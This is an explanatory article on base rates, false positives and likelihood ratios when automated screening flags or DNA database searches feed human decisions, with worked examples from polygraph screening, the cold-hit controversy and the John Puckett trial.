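# Base rates and false accusations when AI flags feed human decisions

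## What does a flag tell you about the person flagged?

In AI triage, an automated system screens a large number of people or cases and passes a few to human officials, who decide what happens next. Police forces compare faces from security cameras with stored photographs. Welfare agencies score benefit claims for signs of fraud, border agencies match travel records against risk profiles, schools scan pupils' accounts for threats, and AI companies scan chatbot conversations for signs of planned violence. Each person or case the system singles out receives a *flag*. Depending on who receives it, a flag can lead to a second look, a letter, a suspended payment or an arrest.

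The main difficulty with flags is that when a system screens very many people and few of them are guilty, it can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones, even if it is rarely wrong about any one person. The problem is older than AI, and doctors know it from screening for rare diseases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook case of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

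### From scan to decision

Suppose a welfare agency checks a million claims. A system scores each claim using data the agency holds, such as declared income, changes of address and bank records. Someone at the agency has to choose a cut-off score. Claims above it get a flag, and the rest go through as usual. A caseworker then opens each flagged file and can close it, ask the claimant for documents, stop the payments or send the case to a prosecutor.

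What she would most like to know is how likely it is that this claimant has committed fraud. That depends on three quantities. The *base rate*, b, is the share of the people screened who really are what the system looks for. *Sensitivity*, s, is the chance that the system flags someone it should flag. The *false positive rate*, q, is the chance that it flags a given innocent person. Together they fix the *precision* of the system, the share of its flags that are correct, which medical writers call positive predictive value:

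precision = (s × b) / (s × b + q × (1 − b))

A developer can estimate s and q by running the system on cases whose answers are already known. The base rate depends on the population the system is used on, and often nobody knows it.

### A million people in counts

Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people and 100 of them are guilty. The system flags 90% of the guilty people and 1% of the innocent people.

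| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 people flagged, 90 are guilty, so precision is 0.9%. There are 111 innocent people on the list for every guilty one.

The 9,999 false flags are the number of innocent people multiplied by q. Since nearly everyone is innocent, N times q is a good approximation, where N is the number of people searched. The expected number of false flags grows with every person the agency adds to the scan, while the number of correct flags can never exceed the number of guilty people.

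Raising sensitivity so that the system caught all 100 guilty people would increase precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Lowering q has a much larger effect. If the system flagged one innocent person in 10,000 (q = 0.01%), it would produce about 100 false flags, and precision would rise to about 47%. For 95% of the flags to be correct, the system would have to produce fewer than five false flags among the million people, or about one for every 211,000 innocent people.

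A single figure for "accuracy" does not show any of this. The system in the table classifies about 99% of the people it screens correctly, and a system that flagged nobody would do so for 99.99% of them. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a reference manual on scientific evidence for American judges, describes a home pregnancy test whose manufacturer advertised it as 99.5% accurate. Only two of the 200 women in the company's results were not pregnant, so it had almost no data on false positives. The developer of a screening system needs far more data on innocent people. To show with reasonable confidence that q is below 0.01%, the developer needs about 30,000 innocent test cases without one false flag.

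Intuition is also a poor guide to how small q is. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that compares each person with 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one indicator, so they match five on average, and their chance of reaching 15 is 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, that makes about 226 false flags. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators chosen in advance is far smaller, about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, but the system flags people who match any 15 of the 1,000.

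This calculation treats the indicators as independent, which they rarely are in real behaviour. It also gives everybody the same q. Suppose some people live or work in places where they encounter the indicators twice as often, so that each one matches them 1% of the time. In this model, their chance of being flagged is about 8%, more than 300 times everyone else's.

### The same sums in odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. With 100 guilty people among the million, the odds that a person picked at random is guilty are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is short in this form:

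posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is guilty than if not. For a yes-or-no flag it equals s divided by q, here 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 9,999, or a 0.9% probability of guilt, as in the table. With q at 0.01%, the likelihood ratio is 9,000 and the posterior odds are 9,000 to 9,999, or a 47% probability of guilt.

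Writing it this way separates the likelihood ratio, which describes how well the system distinguishes guilty from innocent people, from the prior odds, which depend on whom the agency screened and what else it knows about them. Suppose an informant's tip had put one person's chance of guilt at one in ten, and the agency then ran the system on that person alone. The flag would still have a likelihood ratio of 90, but it would raise the odds of guilt from 1:9 to 10:1, a probability of 91%.

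This second situation is a *confirmation case*, where other evidence made the person a suspect before anyone ran the test. The million-person scan is a *trawl*, a search through many people who become suspects only if they match. Forensic laboratories in the UK report DNA matches as likelihood ratios too, capped at one billion according to the Royal Society's *Forensic DNA Analysis*. Statisticians have argued for decades over how a trawl affects the weight of such a match.

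### Two ways to misread a flag

A false positive rate of 1% means the system flags 1% of innocent people. It is easy to misread this as "1% of flagged people are innocent". In the million-person scan, 99.1% of flagged people are innocent. Statisticians call this mistake the *transposed conditional*, because it swaps the probability of a flag given innocence for the probability of innocence given a flag.

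Lawyers call this error the prosecutor's fallacy, a name that comes from Thompson and Schumann (1987), *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. One of the two had talked to an experienced deputy district attorney who reasoned that if the defendant and the culprit share a blood type found in 10% of people, the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty. Thompson and Schumann answer with an analogy. Suppose every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does one person in ten overall. It would be wrong to conclude that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, because most people are not lawyers. The prosecutor had left out the prior odds of guilt. If the other evidence puts the chance of guilt at 20%, the matching blood type raises it to 71%.

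The way an expert words a probability affects how people judge guilt. Thompson and Schumann gave students a robbery case in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's mask. When the expert said there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect were innocent, 16 of 72 students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%. When the expert said that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, three of 72 did. Trained people make the same mistake. Kaye and Stern cite a lawsuit in which the plaintiff presented a p-value of 0.15 (the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) as 85% certainty. A caseworker whose screen reads "error rate 1%" is in much the same position as the first group of students. A message such as "of the last 1,000 people flagged, nine were guilty" would be more useful to her.

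A flag can be informative even if 99% of the people flagged are innocent. Dismissing such flags as worthless resembles what Thompson and Schumann named the defence attorney's fallacy, after hearing this kind of reasoning from a defence lawyer. In their example, the defendant shares a blood type with 1% of the population, and the lawyer argues that the match is irrelevant because 10,000 people in a city of a million have it. In an ordinary trial this argument fails because almost none of those 10,000 people are suspects.

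The argument is stronger in a trawl, because nothing else yet distinguishes the person flagged from the other 10,088 on the list. But the match still matters a great deal. Before the scan, a randomly chosen person had one chance in 10,000 of being guilty. A flagged person has about one in 112, so the odds have risen 90-fold. An investigator who read the 10,089 flagged files would find 90 guilty people, and would expect to find one by reading the same number of files at random. The flag is therefore a very good lead, but an official who treated it as an accusation would be wrong 99 times in 100.

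### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) presented this arithmetic to the US government when the Department of Energy was using polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. A polygraph, or lie detector, records changes in heart rate and other bodily signs while a person answers questions. One table works through a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The report's committee thought real polygraph screening would be less accurate.

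When the test is set to catch 80% of spies, 8 of the 10 spies fail it, along with 1,598 loyal employees. If examiners raise the threshold, only 39 loyal employees and 2 spies fail, but the other 8 spies pass. This stricter test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly. A failure is also much stronger evidence of spying, because its likelihood ratio rises from 5 to about 51. Precision, the share of people failing the test who are spies, rises from 0.5% to about 5%. The National Research Council stressed that such thresholds are policy choices, and the same is true of the cut-off on a fraud score.

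The committee then gave the same test, at the looser setting, to 10,000 imaginary criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of the 4,800 who fail, 4,000 (83%) are guilty. The likelihood ratio is 5 in both groups, and only the prior odds differ. When the National Research Council varied the test's accuracy, the threshold and the base rate, the base rate had by far the largest effect on the number of innocent people implicated for each guilty one.

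The committee derived its figures from a simple statistical model and warned readers not to take them literally, though it expected any credible alternative to give the same orders of magnitude. It also had to guess the base rate. Its best clue was that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. The base rate also depends on what counts as guilt, since far more employees have presumably let something classified slip to a partner than have spied for a foreign power. A welfare agency has the same problem. Its flags may often lead to claims with mistakes and seldom to fraud, so a precision figure means little unless the agency says whether it counted mistakes or fraud.

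The committee advised that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as a basis for action against the employee. It pointed out that doctors can accept imprecise screening when they have a more accurate follow-up test for those who test positive, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. Congress directed the Energy Department to revamp its programme in light of the report, but whether to continue the screening was still an issue in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

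### What a flag can justify

Investigating someone and dismissing them are different decisions, and a flag may inform several others. An official can look closer at the file, question the person, search their home or phone, or arrest them, and a court may eventually convict. Each step generally harms an innocent person more than the one before, so each needs a higher probability of guilt.

As a rough rule from decision theory, a step against a flagged person is worth taking when the probability of guilt exceeds c / (c + m), where c is the harm of taking the step against an innocent person and m is the harm of failing to take it against a guilty one. If overlooking a guilty person is 200 times as bad as spending an hour on an innocent person's file, a closer look is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. A flag from the million-person scan, which implies a 0.9% probability of guilt, is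 enough. For conviction, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes c ten times m, so the probability of guilt would have to exceed 91%.

The harms are hard to measure, and American courts have mostly declined to turn standards of proof into percentages. The law requires reasonable suspicion for a brief police stop, probable cause for an arrest or most searches, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. A 0.9% chance of guilt is far below probable cause, wherever one places it. At 47%, a lawyer could argue that there is probable cause, but arresting everyone on that list would put about 100 innocent people in custody along with 90 guilty ones.

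Investigating a flag also produces new evidence, so a weak flag can legitimately lead to a strong case. Suppose caseworkers check all 10,089 flagged files against records the system never used, clearing 95% of the innocent people and wrongly clearing 10% of the guilty. About 500 innocent and 81 guilty people remain, so the probability of guilt is 14%. That justifies asking someone questions, but it is a poor reason to arrest them. If interviews and documents then clear 98% of the remaining innocent people and 10% of the remaining guilty, 10 innocent and 73 guilty people are left, and the probability rises to 88%.

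These multiplications hold only if each check draws on facts other than those that produced the flag. If a caseworker rereads the bank records the system already scored, they will find the same suspicious pattern, and the odds that the claimant is guilty will still be 1 to 111.

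## Does finding someone through a database search weaken a DNA match?

Forensic laboratories compare DNA samples at a set of places on the genome, called *loci*, where people differ a lot. When two samples agree at every locus tested, the laboratory declares a match and estimates how rare the shared profile is. The *random match probability*, written p, is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have that profile. It corresponds to the false positive rate q of a flagging system. Someone who left the sample will almost always match, so the likelihood ratio of a match is 1 divided by p. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of a 1996 report on DNA evidence, the random match probability and the likelihood ratio contain the same information.

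Suppose p is 1 in 1.1 million. In a confirmation case, a witness names a man, the police take a sample from him, and it matches. Hardly anyone disputes that the likelihood ratio is 1.1 million. In a trawl, the police compare the crime-scene profile with 338,000 profiles on file, and exactly one man matches. (Both numbers come from the San Francisco murder trial of John Puckett.) Lawyers call this a *cold hit*, and statisticians argued for years about whether it is weaker evidence against the man than a match in a confirmation case.

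Pawitan (2022), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, uses a card trick to explain why many people feel that a database search must weaken a DNA match. A magician takes one card from a shuffled pack, lays it face down and asks you to name a card. You say the ten of diamonds, which is the card on the table. The trick impresses people because the chance of a match was 1 in 52. Nobody would be impressed if the magician had looked through the pack face up until he found the ten of diamonds. A detective who searches 338,000 profiles for a match seems to have done much the same.

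### Two rules from the National Research Council

The National Research Council published two reports on DNA evidence in the 1990s. The 1992 committee worried that a search "fishes through the databank, trying out many hypotheses". If one person in 10,000 has a profile, a databank of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of containing a match by coincidence. The committee therefore wanted investigators to treat a cold hit only as grounds for taking a new sample from the person who matched and testing it at loci that the search had not used. The jury would hear only the DNA results from those new loci. Similarly, scientists who notice a pattern in a large set of data often treat it as a hypothesis to test on new data.

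Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, work out the rule's practical effects. Suppose a search of 100,000 people produces one match, on a profile that one person in 10 million has. The laboratory then tests further loci, and the man matches again on a combination that one person in a million has. If the loci are independent, a random person's chance of matching on all of them is 1 in 10 trillion, but the jury would hear only the 1 in a million from the later tests. The rule can also defeat a prosecution, because the original search may use up the good DNA in the crime-scene sample and leave none for testing new loci.

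There was still a practical argument for the rule. The geneticist Newton Morton thought any reduction in the match's weight to account for the search would force the defendant to tell the jury that his profile was already on file, which hints at a criminal record. Retesting avoids this because the jury needs to hear only the new result.

The 1996 committee dropped the retesting rule and recommended multiplying p by N, the number of people in the database. In the example, 338,000 divided by 1.1 million is 0.31, so a "1 in 1.1 million" match becomes roughly "1 in 3". The committee compared the search to tossing coins. If you toss 20 coins once and all land heads, which has about one chance in a million with fair coins, you would suspect the coins. If someone repeats the experiment millions of times, 20 heads will turn up eventually, and that result is little reason to suspect the coins. In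 this comparison, each profile in the database is another repetition of the experiment.

N times p, like N times q, is an expected number of false matches, which only approximates the probability of getting at least one. *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)*, on the blog Probably?, gives the example of a profile shared by one person in ten and a database of ten people. N times p is then 1, but the probability of a match is 65%. For the 338,000 profiles, the exact probability of at least one coincidental match is 26%.

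### The likelihood ratio after a search

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, start from the question a court has to answer, which is whether this man left the sample. After a database search, the evidence on that question is that his profile matches the one from the crime scene and the other 337,999 profiles do not.

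If he is the source, he is certain to match. Everyone else on file is then innocent, and the probability that none of them matches by coincidence is w, which is about 0.74 here. The probability of the evidence is therefore 1 × w.

Now suppose he is not the source. He can match only by coincidence, which has probability p. The others can all fail to match only if the real source is outside the database, because the real source would have matched. Let u be the probability, judged before any DNA testing, that the source is outside the database given that it is not this man. The probability of the evidence is then p × u × w, and dividing one by the other gives:

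likelihood ratio = w / (p × u × w) = (1 / p) × (1 / u)

The w cancels, so the result does not depend on how likely the search was to turn up a coincidental match. Because u is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the result is never smaller than 1/p, the figure for a confirmation case. The extra factor, 1/u, comes from the people the search ruled out. Suppose 2 million people could have left the sample, all equally likely beforehand, and the 338,000 on file are among them. Then u is 1,662,000 / 1,999,999, or about 83%, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.32 million instead of 1.1 million.

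Balding and Donnelly thought the difference would usually be slight, and they suggested that experts could report 1/p, which errs a little in the defendant's favour. They assumed that the test never misses a true match. If it can miss one, the ratio is a little lower, but it stays above 1/p as long as a database that contains the real source is less likely to produce no match than one that does not.

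Donnelly and Friedman derive the same formula in a different way. They add that trawls and confirmation cases are two ends of a scale, since a confirmation case is a trawl through a database of one person. Police often have five or ten people under mild suspicion and test all of them, which is a small trawl.

### A database of everyone on earth

The 1996 rule fails for very large databases. Balding and Donnelly imagine one that holds the profile of every person alive. If the police search it and find exactly one match, that person must be the source, leaving aside laboratory error. Their formula gives the same result, because u is then zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite. Multiplying p by N would instead make the match worthless as evidence. With 8 billion people and a p of 1 in 1.1 million, the product is over 7,000, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

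The 1996 committee accepted that a search of the whole population would settle the matter, and it advised analysts to allow for databases that cover a large part of the population, but it did not explain how. Donnelly and Friedman reply that it could not have done so, because N times p always grows as people join the database. Under the rule, there is therefore no database size beyond which adding more people starts to strengthen the match.

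The rule also makes the order of events matter in a way that is hard to defend. In one case, a shaky eyewitness names a man, and his DNA then matches. In another case with the same evidence, a database search finds him through his DNA, and the same eyewitness then picks him out. Balding and Donnelly could see no reason for a jury to treat the DNA differently in the two cases. (A jury might reasonably treat the eyewitness differently, since the police may have revealed whom they suspected.) They also imagine a defence lawyer whose client has matched in a confirmation case, and who insists that the police run the profile through every database they can find. If nobody else matches, she argues that hundreds of thousands of extra comparisons have weakened the evidence, even though each one has ruled out another possible culprit.

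The committee's coin analogy draws on *multiple testing*, the practice of requiring stronger evidence from each test when a researcher runs many. Someone who tests 100 useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold will find about five that seem to work, and a stricter threshold for each drug reduces the number of false alarms. Balding and Donnelly doubt that this carries over to a trial. The stricter threshold divides a fixed risk of error among all the hypotheses, but a court must decide about only one person. The 337,999 others are not on trial, and the chance that one of them would have matched if all were innocent is irrelevant to whether this man left the sample.

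Donnelly and Friedman prefer a different coin example. Someone drops a biased coin into a piggy bank full of ordinary ones. You take out a handful and toss each coin 20 times. One lands heads every time, and the rest land heads about ten times each. The first is very probably the biased coin, and the ordinary results from the others make this slightly more likely. Unlike in the committee's version, everyone knows that a biased coin exists, just as everyone in a criminal investigation knows that somebody left the sample.

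The strength of the evidence about the coin still depends on how many coins were in the bank, and on this point the intuition behind the 1996 rule has some merit.

### Two hypotheses, one answer

The Danish statistician Stockmarr (1999) defended dividing by N in the journal *Biometrics*. He rejected the coin-tossing argument and used likelihood ratios, as Balding and Donnelly did, but he applied them to the hypothesis "the source is in this database", which the police could have stated before the search. Nobody had any reason to single out this man until the search, so the data themselves suggested the hypothesis "this man is the source", and using the same data to support it looks circular.

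Under Stockmarr's hypothesis, the source is in the database, so he matches and the others do not, which has probability w as before. If the source is outside the database, any one of the 338,000 people in it could be the single coincidental match, so the probability is N × p × w. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / (N × p), or 3.25 here. From the same search, one side gets a likelihood ratio of 1.32 million and the other gets about 3.

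Pawitan's second card example shows that Stockmarr's worry is real. Suppose you draw the ten of diamonds from a pack. This draw would be 52 times as probable if every card were a ten of diamonds as it is with an ordinary pack. The evidence favours the odd pack by 52 to 1, yet nobody would believe in it on this basis, because they thought such a pack very unlikely beforehand. Suppose you had thought there was a 1% chance that someone had filled the pack with copies of a single card, with no idea which card. A pack of tens of diamonds would get one fifty-second of that 1%. The draw multiplies the odds of that pack by 52, so the probability of a rigged pack is still about 1%.

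The same thing happens with the database. The table uses the illustrative figure of 2 million possible sources from above and treats them as equally likely before the search. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic Identification*, give both likelihood ratios in this form.

| | "This man is the source" | "The source is in the database" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1,999,999 | 338,000 to 1,662,000 |
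| Likelihood ratio | about 1,324,000 | about 3.25 |
| Posterior odds | about 0.66 to 1 | about 0.66 to 1 |
| Posterior probability | 40% | 40% |

Once the search has produced exactly one match, the two statements are either both true or both false, because if the source is in the database, he must be the man who matched. They therefore have the same posterior probability, even though one was 338,000 times as probable as the other before the search. The statistician Philip Dawid made this point in a 2001 comment on Stockmarr's paper. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (Meester and Sjerps, 2003) compared Stockmarr's position with Balding and Donnelly's and concluded that the way to resolve the dispute was to look at the posterior odds, on which the two sides never differed.

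You can check the 40% by counting. The search has cleared 337,999 of the 2 million possible sources. Among the 1,662,000 people it did not cover, about 1.5 would be expected to share the profile by chance. The man is one candidate alongside an expected 1.5 others, and 1 divided by 2.5 is 40%. If the police had picked him at random, tested only him and found a match, the same calculation would give 35%, so clearing the other people on file added only about five percentage points.

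Combining the prior odds from one column with the likelihood ratio from the other gives the wrong answer. Donnelly and Friedman's practical objection to the 1996 rule is that it encourages this mistake. Jurors think about the defendant, because he is the person on trial. If they start with prior odds of 1 in 2 million for him and an expert tells them that the DNA evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 3, they will arrive at roughly 1 in 600,000, when the correct answer is 40%.

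It is just as easy to overstate the match. Pawitan proposes a "total" likelihood ratio that multiplies 1/p by the prior odds that the source is in the database. With the figures above, that gives odds of about 224,000 to 1 that this man is the source. This is too high because it assigns him the combined prior odds of all 338,000 people on file.

When the DNA profile is less complete, the probabilities of the two hypotheses can move in opposite directions. Suppose the crime-scene DNA has degraded, and 1 person in 100,000 shares the part that the laboratory can still read. A database of 338,000 innocent people should then produce three or four coincidental matches. If the search finds only one, the source is less likely to be in the database, since he would have added a match of his own. With 2 million possible sources, the probability that he is in the database drops from 17% to 6%. Yet the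 probability that the man who matched is the source rises from 1 in 2 million to the same 6%. Donnelly and Friedman call this the exculpatory match, because under the 1996 rule the man who matched could claim that the DNA evidence helps to clear him.

The N-times-p figure of 1 in 3 is useful to the people who run the database. It is roughly how often a search will produce a match when the culprit is not on file (26% as a probability, as above), and an agency needs it to plan for how many false hits its detectives should expect. But it is not even a rough guide to the chance that the man who matched is innocent. That chance, 60%, depends on how many other people could have left the sample, and N times p does not, so the apparent closeness of 26% or 31% to 60% is misleading.

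### A match of the same strength in a weaker case

Balding and Donnelly's argument concerns only the DNA evidence. They say that the overall case after a trawl may still be weaker than in a confirmation case, "possibly substantially so". Some defendants found this way may have no other evidence against them, and others may have a decent alibi.

Suppose that in a confirmation case the witnesses and other evidence had already put the man's chance of being the source at one in three. A match then raises the odds that he is the source from 1:2 to 550,000:1. After the trawl, a match on the same profile leaves his chance at 40%. Almost any prior suspicion is enough to make the confirmation case stronger. By Donnelly and Friedman's formula, a suspect in the example needs to be only about 1.2 times as likely as the average person to be the source for his match to count for more, overall, than the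 cold hit.

Further investigation can quickly raise or lower the probability that the man is the source, since 40% is close to the middle of the scale. If detectives learn that he lived near the scene at the time, and only one in 20 of the other possible sources did, his odds rise from 0.66 to about 13, or 93%. An alibi that is ten times as likely to turn up for an innocent man as for the real source would instead lower the probability from 40% to 6%. Donnelly and Friedman warn that evidence gathered after a hit deserves more suspicion than evidence from before it, because the police and the witnesses may both want to believe they have the right man. They would leave the defence lawyer to make that argument, which requires no statistics.

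Where a case began still has some effect even when the likelihood ratio is far above 1.1 million. The National Academies chapter points out that with a ratio of 100 million, it hardly matters whether the prior odds were 1:20 or 20:1. That is true of most confirmation cases, but after a trawl among 2 million possible sources, the prior odds are nearer 1 in 2 million. A match of that strength then gives a 98% probability that the matched person is the source. The remaining chance of a mistake is about 2%, compared with almost none in a confirmation case.

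DNA can also only show who left the sample. Other evidence must establish how it got there and whether that person committed the crime.

### How often a cold hit names the wrong person

A single defendant's probability of being the source is one thing, and the error rate of cold hits in general is another. Song and colleagues (2009) estimated the latter in *Average Probability That a "Cold Hit" in a DNA Database Search Results in an Erroneous Attribution*. They considered a long series of cases in which a search finds a match and there is no other evidence. If everyone in the population is equally likely to have left the sample, the average probability that the hit names the wrong person is about

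(number of people outside the database) × (average match probability)

The average match probability is the chance that two people picked at random share a profile. For a population of 2 million, a database of 338,000 and an average match probability of one in a billion, the chance that a hit is wrong is 0.17%, or about one in 600. Song and colleagues also found that the average chance that someone else outside the database shares the profile is about twice as high. That chance includes both wrong hits, where the real source is always outside the database, and correct hits where an innocent person who is not on file has the same profile.

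The formula is an approximation for rare profiles. When p is 1 in 1.1 million, it gives 1.5, which cannot be a probability; the exact calculation gives the earlier figure of 60%. An average over many cases may also be a poor guide to any one case. Most cases with full profiles carry a negligible risk, but a few with partial profiles carry a large one, which the average understates.

A growing database can also worsen the problem that Song and colleagues average over. Slooten and Meester (2017), in *Forensic identification*, calculate the long-run share of single matches that name the right person, without assuming that everyone is equally likely to be the culprit. The odds that a single match is right are 1 / (N × p) times the prior odds that the culprit is on file, where N is the size of the database and p is the random match probability. Suppose a database of 338,000 known offenders has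 an even chance of containing the culprit, and p is 1 in 1.1 million. Then 76% of its single matches are right. If the authorities double its size by adding people who rarely commit such crimes, so that the chance of its containing the culprit rises only to 55%, the share falls to 67%. The bigger database solves more cases, but a larger proportion of its matches are wrong. For the share to rise, the doubling would have had to lift the chance of the culprit being on file above two in three.

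The number of matching pairs in a database is a poor measure of the risk to a particular person on file. When Arizona's Department of Public Safety searched its database of 65,000 people for matching profiles, it found 122 pairs who agreed at nine of the 13 loci, and the blog Probably? cites this as a sign that matches between different people are not so rare. But 65,000 people make 2.1 billion pairs, so about one pair in 17 million matched, and a pair could match at any nine of the 13 loci, which allows 715 combinations. An investigator with a crime-scene profile makes only 65,000 comparisons, at whatever loci the sample allows.

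### What is still in dispute

Statisticians broadly agree about the posterior odds but still disagree about what an expert should tell a jury. In 2006, Storvik and Egeland wrote in *The DNA database search controversy revisited* that most experts preferred the likelihood ratio to the N-times-p rule, but choosing a likelihood ratio is awkward too.

In court, the expert usually reports the likelihood ratio and the jury supplies the prior odds. After a database search the two are no longer separate, because the ratio for "this man is the source" contains u, which depends on how likely the source was to be outside the database. That is a judgement about the non-DNA evidence. Stockmarr's ratio avoids such judgements only if everyone in the database was equally likely to be the source, which is seldom true when some live next door to the crime scene and others are in prison. Slooten and Meester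 (2017) treat this as a real difficulty for the usual division between expert and jury. Reporting 1/p avoids the difficulty but slightly understates the evidence, and it seems the most defensible choice provided the jury also learns how little other evidence there may be against the man.

Pawitan reaches 1/p directly, by treating each possible source as a separate hypothesis that anyone could have listed before the search. On this view the search neither strengthens nor weakens the evidence. He objects to Donnelly and Friedman's larger figure with the example of a database of newborn babies. The source cannot be in such a database, so any match must be a coincidence, yet Donnelly and Friedman's formula still gives a likelihood ratio of 1/p. The objection looks weaker once the prior odds are included, because a newborn's prior odds of being the source are zero, and multiplying them by 1.1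 million still gives zero.

In a real case, the harder disagreement is over how many people could have left the sample, which Donnelly and Friedman's critics and supporters alike have to guess. The 40% above assumes 2 million possible sources. With 500,000, the same cold hit gives 87%, and with 20 million it gives 5%. The calculation also simplifies by treating all of them as equally likely. If each person on file was five times as likely as an outsider to be the source, which is plausible for a database of violent offenders, the 40% becomes 77%. No laboratory can supply the number of possible sources or their relative likelihood, and lawyers on either side can find reasons to argue for higher or lower figures.

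A match is also weaker evidence when a relative of the suspect could be the source, because relatives share far more DNA than strangers do. Slooten and Meester (2017) give the example of a suspect with a profile that one person in 10 million has, and three brothers who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it. If the other evidence gives the suspect a 40% chance of being the source and each brother 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 million to about 2,000. Laboratory error can also produce a false match, and is often a more likely explanation for one than coincidence. Donnelly and Friedman argue that the only errors that matter are those that would produce a match with this particular suspect. They think such errors are less likely in a trawl than in many confirmation cases, because a laboratory profiled him for the database at a different time from the crime sample, and often in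 a different place.

Dividing by N has also reappeared in *familial searching*, where police search a database for a relative of an unknown offender. An American working group on DNA methods recommended dividing the likelihood ratio for kinship by the size of the database and following up the lead only if the result is still large. Slooten and Meester (2012) object that this quotient is not the likelihood ratio for kinship. It is closer to posterior odds, with each person in the database starting at about 1 in N. Dividing by N is a reasonable way to decide which leads to follow up, as long as nobody later presents the quotient in court as the strength of the evidence.

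## How have courts handled people found by DNA searches?

The search of 338,000 profiles that led to John Puckett was meant to solve a 1972 murder. His trial shows what a jury may and may not hear about a cold hit. The two leading American appeal rulings came from other cases, with far stronger DNA evidence.

### The trial of John Puckett

In December 1972, someone sexually assaulted, strangled and stabbed Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse, in her San Francisco flat. Her landlady encountered the killer and described him as a heavy-set white man of medium height with curly brown hair and a beard. According to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), the main suspect was Robert Baker, who had recently escaped from a mental hospital. Two weeks before the murder, he had sexually assaulted a woman who lived four blocks away. Police also found a bloodstained parking ticket in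 his van, and the blood was Sylvester's type. Prosecutors never charged him with the murder, and he died in 1978.

In 2003 the police reopened the case and found a slide of sperm from the autopsy. The DNA had degraded so badly that the laboratory could read only five and a half of the usual 13 loci. California required at least seven for a database search, so the laboratory added two loci with inconclusive readings, one of which had three possible interpretations. The search returned only Puckett's name. He was about 70, and in 1977 a court had convicted him of raping two women and sexually assaulting a third. He told detectives he had never seen Sylvester, and he volunteered a second DNA sample, which also matched. None of the fingerprints in the flat were his. He had lived in San Francisco in 1972, but the police could not place him in the neighbourhood on the day Sylvester died.

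At the trial in 2008, the jury heard that about 1 in 1.1 million white Americans would have the profile. The three women from the 1977 case testified about what he had done to them. The judge did not let the defence say that a database search had found Puckett, give the 1 in 3 figure (N times p), or mention Baker. During deliberations, the jurors sent a note asking how Puckett had become "a person of interest", and the judge told them not to speculate. Humes (2009), in *Guilt by the Numbers*, reports that the judge later asked the lawyers to agree on a statement giving the jury the 1 in 3 figure, but they could not settle the wording. The jury convicted Puckett of first-degree murder, and he received a life sentence. He died in July 2010, before a court heard his appeal.

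Jurors told the Los Angeles Times that the 1 in 1.1 million figure had been pivotal. One of them, Joe Deluca, when asked about the 1 in 3 figure, said it "would have changed a lot of things". This is good evidence that the choice of number mattered, but not that 1 in 3 was the right number. The defence wanted to present the 1 in 3 figure as the chance that the match was a coincidence. David Kaye, a legal scholar and co-author of the judges' reference guide on statistics, argues in *Good point bad math DNA database* (2013) that this would have misled the jury too, because the figure is about the search, not about Puckett.

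The prosecutor had given the defence a better argument. He told the jury that California had 18 million residents in 1972, about half of them men, so only eight or nine men in the state could have left the sample, and Puckett was one of them. On that evidence alone, the chance that Puckett left it is about one in nine. Any stronger case against him had to rest on his record, his age and the fact that he had lived in the city. The jury would have been more likely to notice this if it had known how the police found him.

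### Two appeal rulings and a critic

In 1999 someone stabbed Dennis Dolinger to death in his Washington home and left their own blood at the scene. The police arrested a man who had used Dolinger's credit card, but his DNA did not match the blood. The FBI had typed the blood at 13 loci. A search of Virginia's database, which held eight of those loci for each of 101,905 offenders, found a match with Raymond Jenkins. A fresh sample from Jenkins then matched at all 13. The FBI estimated that at most one person in 26 quintillion (26 followed by 18 zeros) would have that profile.

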